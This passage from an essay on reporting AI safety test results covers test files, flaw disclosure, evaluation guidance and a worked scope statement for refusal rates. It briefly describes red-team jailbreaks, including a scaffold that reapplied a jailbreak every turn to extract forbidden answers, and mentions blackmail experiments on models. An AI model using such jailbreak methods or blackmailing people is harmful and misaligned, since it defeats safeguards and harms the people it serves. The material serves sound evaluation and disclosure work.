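The EICAR file is antivirus software's close equivalent to a harness demonstration. It is a harmless string of 68 characters that the makers of most antivirus programs have agreed to treat as a virus. Researchers created it in the early 1990s so that helpdesk staff could read it to a customer over the telephone. The customer typed it into a file, and the antivirus program raised an alarm if it was running. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares using a real virus for this test to setting fire to an office dustbin to check the smoke detector.

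The EICAR file works more like the test button on a smoke detector. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the antivirus-testing standards body AMTSO, explains that detecting the file shows that an antivirus program is installed and active, but not that it is configured properly or can detect any real virus. The program recognises the string because its developers programmed it to, just as attacks on 0DIN's mock server succeed because 0DIN scripted the server to let them.

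Some testers used the file to compare products anyway, or altered it to see which programs still detected it. AMTSO objects that there is no reason for a program to detect an altered version, which is harmless and no longer matches the agreed string. A program that ignores it may be working correctly. Abrams (1999) had already warned users not to be "deceived into believing you are learning something which you are not".

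AMTSO partly blames the name "test file", because people associate it with tests that compare products. It would prefer "installation check file" but doubts that anyone will adopt the term.

An older virus simulator shows what can happen when testers use a demonstration as a measurement. The simulator was not a virus, but antivirus companies added detection for it to avoid losing marks in comparative tests. This improved their scores without making customers any safer.

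The EICAR file contains its own name, and antivirus programs usually report it under a name that identifies it as a test, such as "EICAR-AV-Test". In an AI testing tool, a mock model could include a similar marker in every reply, and the harness could print "mock replies detected" on the report. This warning would also appear if a user forgot to replace a separate mock server with the real product.

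Such a marker must have a strict definition. A worm once began with the EICAR string, and many antivirus programs misidentified it as the harmless test file. In 2003 EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the definition so that almost nothing could follow the string's 68 characters. A harness would similarly need to check that a real model had not quoted the marker.

AMTSO also describes CloudCar, a type of harmless file that only an antivirus company's online service can detect. Testers use it to check that their laboratory network hasn't cut the product off from that service. An AI company could agree with testers on a harmless phrase that its live filter always blocks. If the phrase got through, the tester would know that the test was bypassing the filter, but a block would show only that the filter was switched on.

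### React2Shell

In December 2025, many people mistook faulty demonstration code for a real test. The security researcher Lachlan Davidson had found a flaw in React, software used to build many websites. The flaw, later called React2Shell, let an outsider run code on a vulnerable server without logging in, and had a CVSS severity score of 10 out of 10. Davidson reported it privately to Meta on 29 November, and the developers published a warning and a fix on 3 December.

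Supposed proofs of concept for the React2Shell flaw appeared within hours of its disclosure. Davidson, who discovered the flaw, warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that many were not genuine. These worked only if a website's developer had deliberately given outsiders access to dangerous functions, which the real flaw did not require. Publications and some vulnerability databases had nevertheless referred to them.

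Davidson's main concern was false negatives. A defender who ran the faulty code against an ordinary unpatched server would see the attack fail and might conclude that the server was safe. But the attack would also have failed on a patched server, so the result was almost no evidence of safety (a likelihood ratio of about 1), as with a scan of a mock model.

Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed on 4 December that a working exploit was public, and CISA added the flaw to its catalogue the next day. The evidence for the three claims became public on three successive days, so a report that was accurate on the first day could be out of date by the third.

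The faulty code kept circulating alongside the real exploits. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) reports that by noon on 10 December, the security company VulnCheck had approved 128 supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub and rejected another 127. It describes the first wave as almost entirely useless and AI-generated. Earlier that year, *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) had warned that broken AI-generated exploits were creating blind spots for people who write attack-detection software.

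Attackers used faulty code too. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services saw many of them trying public exploits that did not work. The failed attempts still filled security logs with entries that might hide a more skilful attack.

React2Shell also caused false alarms. Some scanning tools were good at finding unpatched software, but certain hosting companies had added protections that stopped the attack. Davidson warned that many reports based on the scans might be wrong. The scanners had tested only one component of the system, and the danger also depended on the rest of it, including the host's protections.

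Counting successful exploits could also mislead. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) reports that most of the successful exploits Microsoft saw came from *red teams*, people who attack a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. Microsoft also saw real attacks, but counting every successful exploit as one would have greatly overestimated their number.

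### Coordinated disclosure

Davidson followed a practice called *coordinated disclosure*. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the company responsible, which confirms it and prepares a fix. They then publicly warn users which software is affected and tell them what to do. The researcher may withhold the details of the attack until users have had time to install the fix.

Carapace's *React2Shell*, an advisory from Davidson's employer, shows how much a warning can disclose without helping an attacker. Carapace named the vulnerable component and said that the flaw also affected Next.js, a popular tool for building websites with React, in its default configuration. Readers could tell that they might be at risk even if they had never changed a setting. Carapace promised to publish technical details and a proof of concept later.

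Withholding the details left defenders with only fake demonstrations for checking their servers. Davidson could not offer a certain way to tell whether a server was vulnerable and advised people to install the fix if in doubt. The details stayed secret for only about 30 hours before someone else published a working exploit. Davidson released the original code several hours later, when keeping it private would have protected hardly anyone.

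Those 30 hours still gave defenders time to install the fix. Davidson also reduced the harm from the fakes by explaining what they got wrong without revealing how the real attack worked. AI developers who withhold dangerous test details can likewise state which version they tested and what the result covers.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) discourages companies from revealing too little. If a company announces a flaw without any details, NVD assumes the worst and gives it the maximum score of 10. This follows Milgrom's advice to treat a seller's silence as bad news. However, readers can't tell from a 10 alone whether the flaw is known to be extremely severe or the company gave no details.

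### What carries over to AI

The three claims carry over well. For the customer-service assistant, they might look like this:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The assistant once revealed a customer's address to a tester | A transcript and the number of attempts |
| Exploit | A known method makes it reveal addresses repeatedly | The method's success rate on the live assistant |
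| Attack | Someone has used the method to get a real customer's address | Logs or a confirmed complaint |

Cisco's attacks on DeepSeek R1 support the second claim, but only for the downloaded model.

Security researchers' idea that a flaw is either present or fixed is harder to apply to AI models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that these models have no clear boundary between an exploited state and a normal one. Suppose an attack on an AI assistant works in 2% of attempts. If the company tries the attack ten times, it has an 82% chance of seeing no failure and may dismiss the report. An attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Some ordinary exploits are also unreliable, but this is normal for AI models, so a report needs to give the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

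Fixes are also harder to confirm. A website's owner can check whether the site's version of React includes the fix. An AI company may train its model to refuse a reported request, or add a filter for it, and find that a reworded request still works. The company can show that the attack now succeeds less often on the requests it tried, but it usually can't show that the flaw is gone.

Identifying the affected version can also be harder for AI models. The React2Shell warning listed the affected version numbers, but when a company updates a hosted AI model without announcing it, it can become impossible for anyone outside the company to reproduce a reported failure. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most recorded only the model's name or left other details to an open-ended box. Developers told the researchers that they also needed to know the version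 and how the user had reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product.

The provider of a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once, so researchers may need to keep an attack secret for less time than they would for software that thousands of companies must update themselves. This doesn't help with downloaded copies of open-weight models, or when the same attack works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the researcher has to contact each company.

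*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly covered AI security in their disclosure policies. To make reporting easier, Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it, so they have to separate actual harm from possible harm.

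## Reporting rules for AI evaluations, with a worked example

SPEC and MLCommons enforce labels on their own benchmarks, but nobody can do this for AI safety tests in general. Developers, governments and researchers have instead published advice on what a report should contain. Nearly all of it is voluntary, though a few laws limit what companies may claim.

### Matching the test to the claim

In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to state what kind of claim a test is meant to support, because each kind needs a different set-up:

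| Claim | Set-up | Details to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The scaffold, tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up suits the claim |
| Model A does better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of them | The shared set-up and its known limits |
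| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards in place, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

A test that suits one claim may not suit another. UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and built a scaffold that reapplied it at every turn of a conversation. With it, they got forbidden answers across the malicious security requests that OpenAI had supplied. Testing the same requests without the scaffold would have supported only a claim about resistance to simpler attacks. OpenAI warns of the opposite mistake, in which testers with far more resources than any real attacker make a weakness look worse than it is.

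Using the same test set-up matters more than using the strongest one when results will be compared. When METR added tasks to its time-horizon test and moved to different testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up.

OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success, because a low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. An attack that costs $10 and works 1% of the time costs $1,000 per success on average, which many criminals could afford.

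OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its playbook does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment or for *propensity*, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Anthropic's blackmail experiments were tests of this kind. OpenAI explains that a scaffold that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves, and that nobody yet understands this well. This leaves a large gap, because an evaluator who reports "no signs of deception" has no agreed set-up to follow.

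### What a report should contain

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists the minimum that evaluators should report for almost any evaluation: the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the version and settings of the model or system, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

ISED recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so its four-point lead may be luck. But overlapping intervals are only a rough guide. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question can reveal a real difference even when the intervals overlap.

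NIST AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks, still seems to be a draft. NIST published it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, and an international guide published in July still linked to the draft. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond a test's intended scope. This advice applies directly to demonstrations, but companies are free to ignore it. In November NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on testing how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

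The July guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It is the network's first guidance on best practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, state what the definition excludes, and check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

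The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, which is where people turn a model's score into a claim about a product. It also leaves out safeguard tests, even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It therefore contains little about the meaning of refusal rates, which are among the most common safety figures.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the checklist that Reed and colleagues used to compare three model reports, is much more detailed, with 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. Developers must state whether any version they tested was identical to the one they released, and which safeguards were on. If they tested only an earlier version, they must estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released model to get full marks. They must also describe what evidence would have changed their conclusion.

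One of STREAM's sample answers shows how such a statement can work. A fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory problems. The test is easier than real laboratory work, and science undergraduates score 60% on it. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of that skill, and the developer would run more tests. A single pass mark would hide this difference in the strength of the evidence.

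STREAM gives no credit for details that appear only in another document, such as the paper that introduced a benchmark. This makes reports longer, but readers don't have to search for the conditions of a test. A report can get full marks for describing a bad test perfectly, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM scores to judge whether a model is safe.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people behind a test. It recommends that reports cover the evaluators' expertise, how they were chosen, who paid them, what access and time they had, and whether anyone reviewed the work. Companies leave out these details most often. In 20 reports on leading models, the average score for disclosing how evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15 out of 2.

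Staufer and colleagues also propose *obsolescence criteria*, events after which a result no longer applies. Their examples are substantial further training, a change to part of the system and a change in how people use it. A reader who finds an old result could then check whether any of these events has happened.

| Guidance | Status | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company's recommendations | Tests of ability and safeguards, and comparisons | Misalignment and propensity |
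| ISED | Government advice | Evaluation reports in general | How much of a test to keep secret |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Automated benchmarks | Other kinds of test |
| International Network | Voluntary guidance | Running existing automated tests, mainly of ability | Interpretation, safeguards and propensity |
| STREAM | Researchers' proposal | Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | Whether the tests themselves are good |
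| Audit cards | Researchers' proposal | Who did the test, with what access and under what incentives | Who should see the confidential parts |

The documents overlap on most of what a reader needs to know, including the evaluation's purpose, the exact system tested, the method and the limits. None of them provides a standard sentence for a customer-service company to print beside a refusal rate, as MLCommons does for unverified speed scores.

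### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to following it and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. According to the International Network, an appendix to that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means the score reflects what the model did rather than a fault in the test. *Reproducibility* means someone else repeating the test should get similar results.

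A mock-model run offered as evidence about a product would fail the external validity requirement, and so would a test of a bare model unless the developer could show that the result also applied to the product. Companies that don't sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. As adopted, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. But signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases, so a buyer may never learn how a developer met the external validity requirement.

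California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

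A developer that knowingly cited a mock run as proof that its model couldn't help make a biological weapon would have trouble using that exemption. It is much less clear whether the exemption would cover an honest engineer's over-broad summary of a real test. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim about the refusal rate of a shop's chatbot would almost never involve a risk that large.

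Ordinary advertising law covers more of these cases. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, a claim that went further than the evidence. According to the FTC, the model behind the detector had been developed to classify academic writing, and independent testing found that it was only 53% accurate on general text.

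### A real model without its filters

A *scope statement* is a short text attached to a test result. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests three questions for the statement to answer: what is the claim, what was tested, and what evidence connects the two? A useful scope statement also says what the testers left out and what would change their conclusion.

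In this invented example, the company with the customer-service assistant is considering a new model from its supplier. An engineer writes 300 harmful requests, such as one for help with refund fraud, and sends each once to the model through the supplier's API. The test does not include the company's instructions, filters or tools. The model complies with two of the requests, a failure rate of 0.67%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.4%.

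Someone in marketing then writes this:

> Our AI assistant is 99.3% safe. In rigorous testing, it blocked virtually every harmful request, with a failure rate of less than 1%.

The numbers come from the test, but almost every phrase invites a false belief:

| Phrase | What a reader may believe | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI assistant" | The engineer tested what customers use | The engineer tested only the model |
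| "99.3% safe" | Almost all conversations with customers are safe | The model refused 298 of 300 harmful requests, and the test didn't cover other dangers, such as invented refund policies |
| "blocked" | The company's filters work | There were no filters |
| "virtually every harmful request" | The assistant can resist a determined attacker | The engineer sent each request once and never reworded it after a refusal |
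| "less than 1%" | The true rate is below 1% | The interval extends to 2.4% |

The summary could be wrong in either direction. The company's filters might block both requests that succeeded, making the assistant safer than the model. But the assistant can look up orders and hold long conversations, which gives it ways to fail that the model alone doesn't have.

A corrected version might read:

> One snapshot of our supplier's model, tested without our filters, a system prompt or tools, complied with 2 of 300 scripted harmful requests (0.67%, 95% interval 0.2% to 2.4%). We tested example-model-2026-10-05 through the supplier's API on 12 November 2026. Our engineer wrote the requests in English, and we sent each one once. A second person read all 300 replies and agreed with the scores. The result supports the claim that this snapshot, on its own, complies with fewer than 3% of requests like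 these. We decided before the test that we would drop this claim if there were four or more failures. The result will stop applying if we choose a different snapshot. It is not a failure rate for the assistant that customers use, which we have not yet tested. We also did not test reworded requests, long conversations, other languages or the protection of customers' data.

The cutoff of four failures comes from the interval. With three failures, its upper end would be 2.9%, but with four it would be 3.4%, too high to support a claim of "fewer than 3%". This makes the test fairly severe, since a model that complied with 3% of such requests would have only about a 2% chance of three or fewer failures. But a model with a true rate of 1% would still miss the target about 35% of the time. To reject fewer good models without accepting more bad ones, the company would have to test more requests.

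The sentence about the second reader matters because, when failures are this rare, a few scoring errors can outnumber the recorded failures. Suppose this person had checked only 50 of the 298 replies that the scorer passed and found no mistakes. As many as 15 of the 298 could still plausibly be missed failures, which would raise the failure rate from 0.67% to almost 6%. Reading 300 short replies takes only a few hours.

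If the engineer wrote the 300 requests as ten wordings of each of 30 ideas, the replies would not be independent and the interval would probably be too narrow. If both failures came from the same idea, the company could also report that the model complied with at least one wording for 1 of the 30 ideas (3.3%, with an interval of about 0.6% to 17%). This figure may better reflect the risk from an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works.

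### The same table from a mock model

Before the real test, the engineer had tried the harness on a mock model scripted to give 298 refusals and two harmful replies. The harness printed the same 0.67% failure rate, but only because the engineer had written that rate into the script.

A colleague who found the file could easily write "Our safety tests show a 99.3% refusal rate." Any conclusion a reader drew from this about an AI model would be unsupported. Adding "in preliminary testing" would not help, because it implies a small test of the model when there was no such test.

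The corrected version needs a different number as well as a different description:

> This software check did not test an AI model, so it is not evidence about the safety of any model or product. On 10 November 2026 we ran the harness on a script that returned 298 refusals and 2 harmful replies. The harness flagged both harmful replies and none of the refusals. This supports the claim that it can load our requests, score replies like these and add up the results. A single wrong score would have meant that the harness needed fixing. We did not test how it scores replies from a real model.

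The headline is now 300 correct scores out of 300, which describes how well the testing software worked. The 0.67% failure rate does not appear, so nobody can copy it into a slide by accident. Someone could still misread "300 of 300" as a perfect safety score, so the statement "no AI model was tested" comes first.

Writing the statement also reveals that the check hardly tested whether the scorer can recognise a harmful reply, because the script contained only two. A script with 150 harmful and 150 harmless replies would test the scorer better, and few people would present the resulting 50% failure rate as evidence that a product is safe. Even then, scripted replies are usually more clear-cut than those of real models, which may start by refusing and then help.

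### Will anyone read it?

The corrected statement about the real model is well over 100 words long, and most people will read only the beginning. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a small outside organisation's response to NIST's draft, makes the related point that evaluation results increasingly reach people who decide on insurance, certification and legal compliance, and that readers without technical training may not understand the caveats.

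This is another reason to put the most important limits in the first sentence. "One snapshot of our supplier's model, tested without our filters, complied with 2 of 300 scripted harmful requests" is only 18 words long and fits on a slide. The other limits can stay with the full results for readers who have to make a decision. An insurer, for example, needs to see the request not to use the figure as a failure rate for the assistant.

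A careless writer could still cut the words about the filters, so the company should also correct misleading versions when it sees them.

### Caveats that protect only the writer

A company's lawyers may prefer a sentence like "Results may vary", which has the same weakness as the standard disclaimers on dietary supplements. It could even make things worse if managers feel free to exaggerate in the headline because a disclaimer follows. The FTC advises advertisers that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one.

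McCaslin and colleagues tried to make it hard to give empty answers. They replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether it describes the question-writers' experience in the field. They also had five people score two reports using a late draft of STREAM, and clarified the criteria in response. A simpler check for a single sentence is whether it could appear unchanged in another product's report. "Results may vary" would fit any report, but "We sent each request once, in English" would fit only if the other company had done the same.

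Companies can also use specific caveats to avoid blame. A company could list 60 things it didn't test and, after an accident, point to the relevant one. The list would be accurate, but few readers would notice the item that mattered to them. A scope statement should therefore name the gaps between the test and the claim readers are most likely to make. For a customer-service assistant, these include untested filters and customер data, but not untested skills that the job doesn't require.

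The choice of which untested areas to list still depends on the writer's honesty. A company that knows its assistant gives out addresses could list "other languages" as untested and leave out privacy. A scope statement can't prevent this, but if the company falsely stated that it "did not test" privacy, a regulator or a former employee could disprove the claim.

### Secrets and spoiled tests

Publishing the details of some tests can help people who want to cause harm. A question about how to make a pathogen more contagious may contain useful information, and a full account of a successful jailbreak is a set of instructions for repeating it. An attacker could even use a list of untested areas to decide where to start.

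ISED suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result, governments and other trusted bodies may get sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need the exact attack to fix the problem. Instead of publishing a dangerous set of questions, the evaluator can explain how people created and checked it, perhaps with some harmless synthetic examples. Those examples need a clear label because someone may otherwise include them in test results.

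Under STREAM, a developer can withhold a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. SB 53 also lets developers redact their published reports for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years.

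Under these arrangements, readers have to trust someone who has seen the evidence, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's redacted reports have already shown the problems with that. But the objection applies mainly to test questions and attack methods, and the scope statement for the 300 requests contains neither. Disclosing that nobody tested other languages gives an attacker little help, since they could easily have tried French anyway, but it informs a Canadian buyer who might not have thought to ask. If the company knows of a specific weakness that attackers could exploit, it can fix it first and publish the details later, as software companies do.

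Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test if developers train later models on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators can partly prevent this by putting a *canary string*, a unique piece of text, in the test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the questions copy the string too.

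ISED recommends keeping some of each test private. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores on the two parts. If the parts are equally difficult and a model gets 95% on the public questions but 80% on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones or something very similar. ISED thinks the private share may have to be large, since developers can use even a few published questions to generate many similar ones for training. Experts still disagree about how large it should be.

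Keeping questions private makes a test harder to spoil, but outsiders then can't check whether the answers are right or whether the requests resemble real ones. As a compromise, STREAM requires at least one example, with sensitive parts hidden if necessary, and a statement of whether it is typical of the test. The company in the example could publish its refund-fraud request, keep the other 299 private, and replace any request that it makes public.

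### The cost of reporting

Extra reporting also takes time that a small company may not have, but McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many of STREAM's criteria needed only a few sentences. ISED adds that the amount of disclosure should depend on how much harm the system could do, so a shop's chatbot needs less than a model that might help someone make a weapon.

The log of the 300-request run should already contain the snapshot, the date, the settings and the number of failures, so the harness could fill in that part of the scope statement automatically. The company would still have to set its limit before the test, have someone read the replies, and decide which gaps matter to its customers. Those steps take longer than writing the statement, but the company would need them to interpret the result even if it published nothing.
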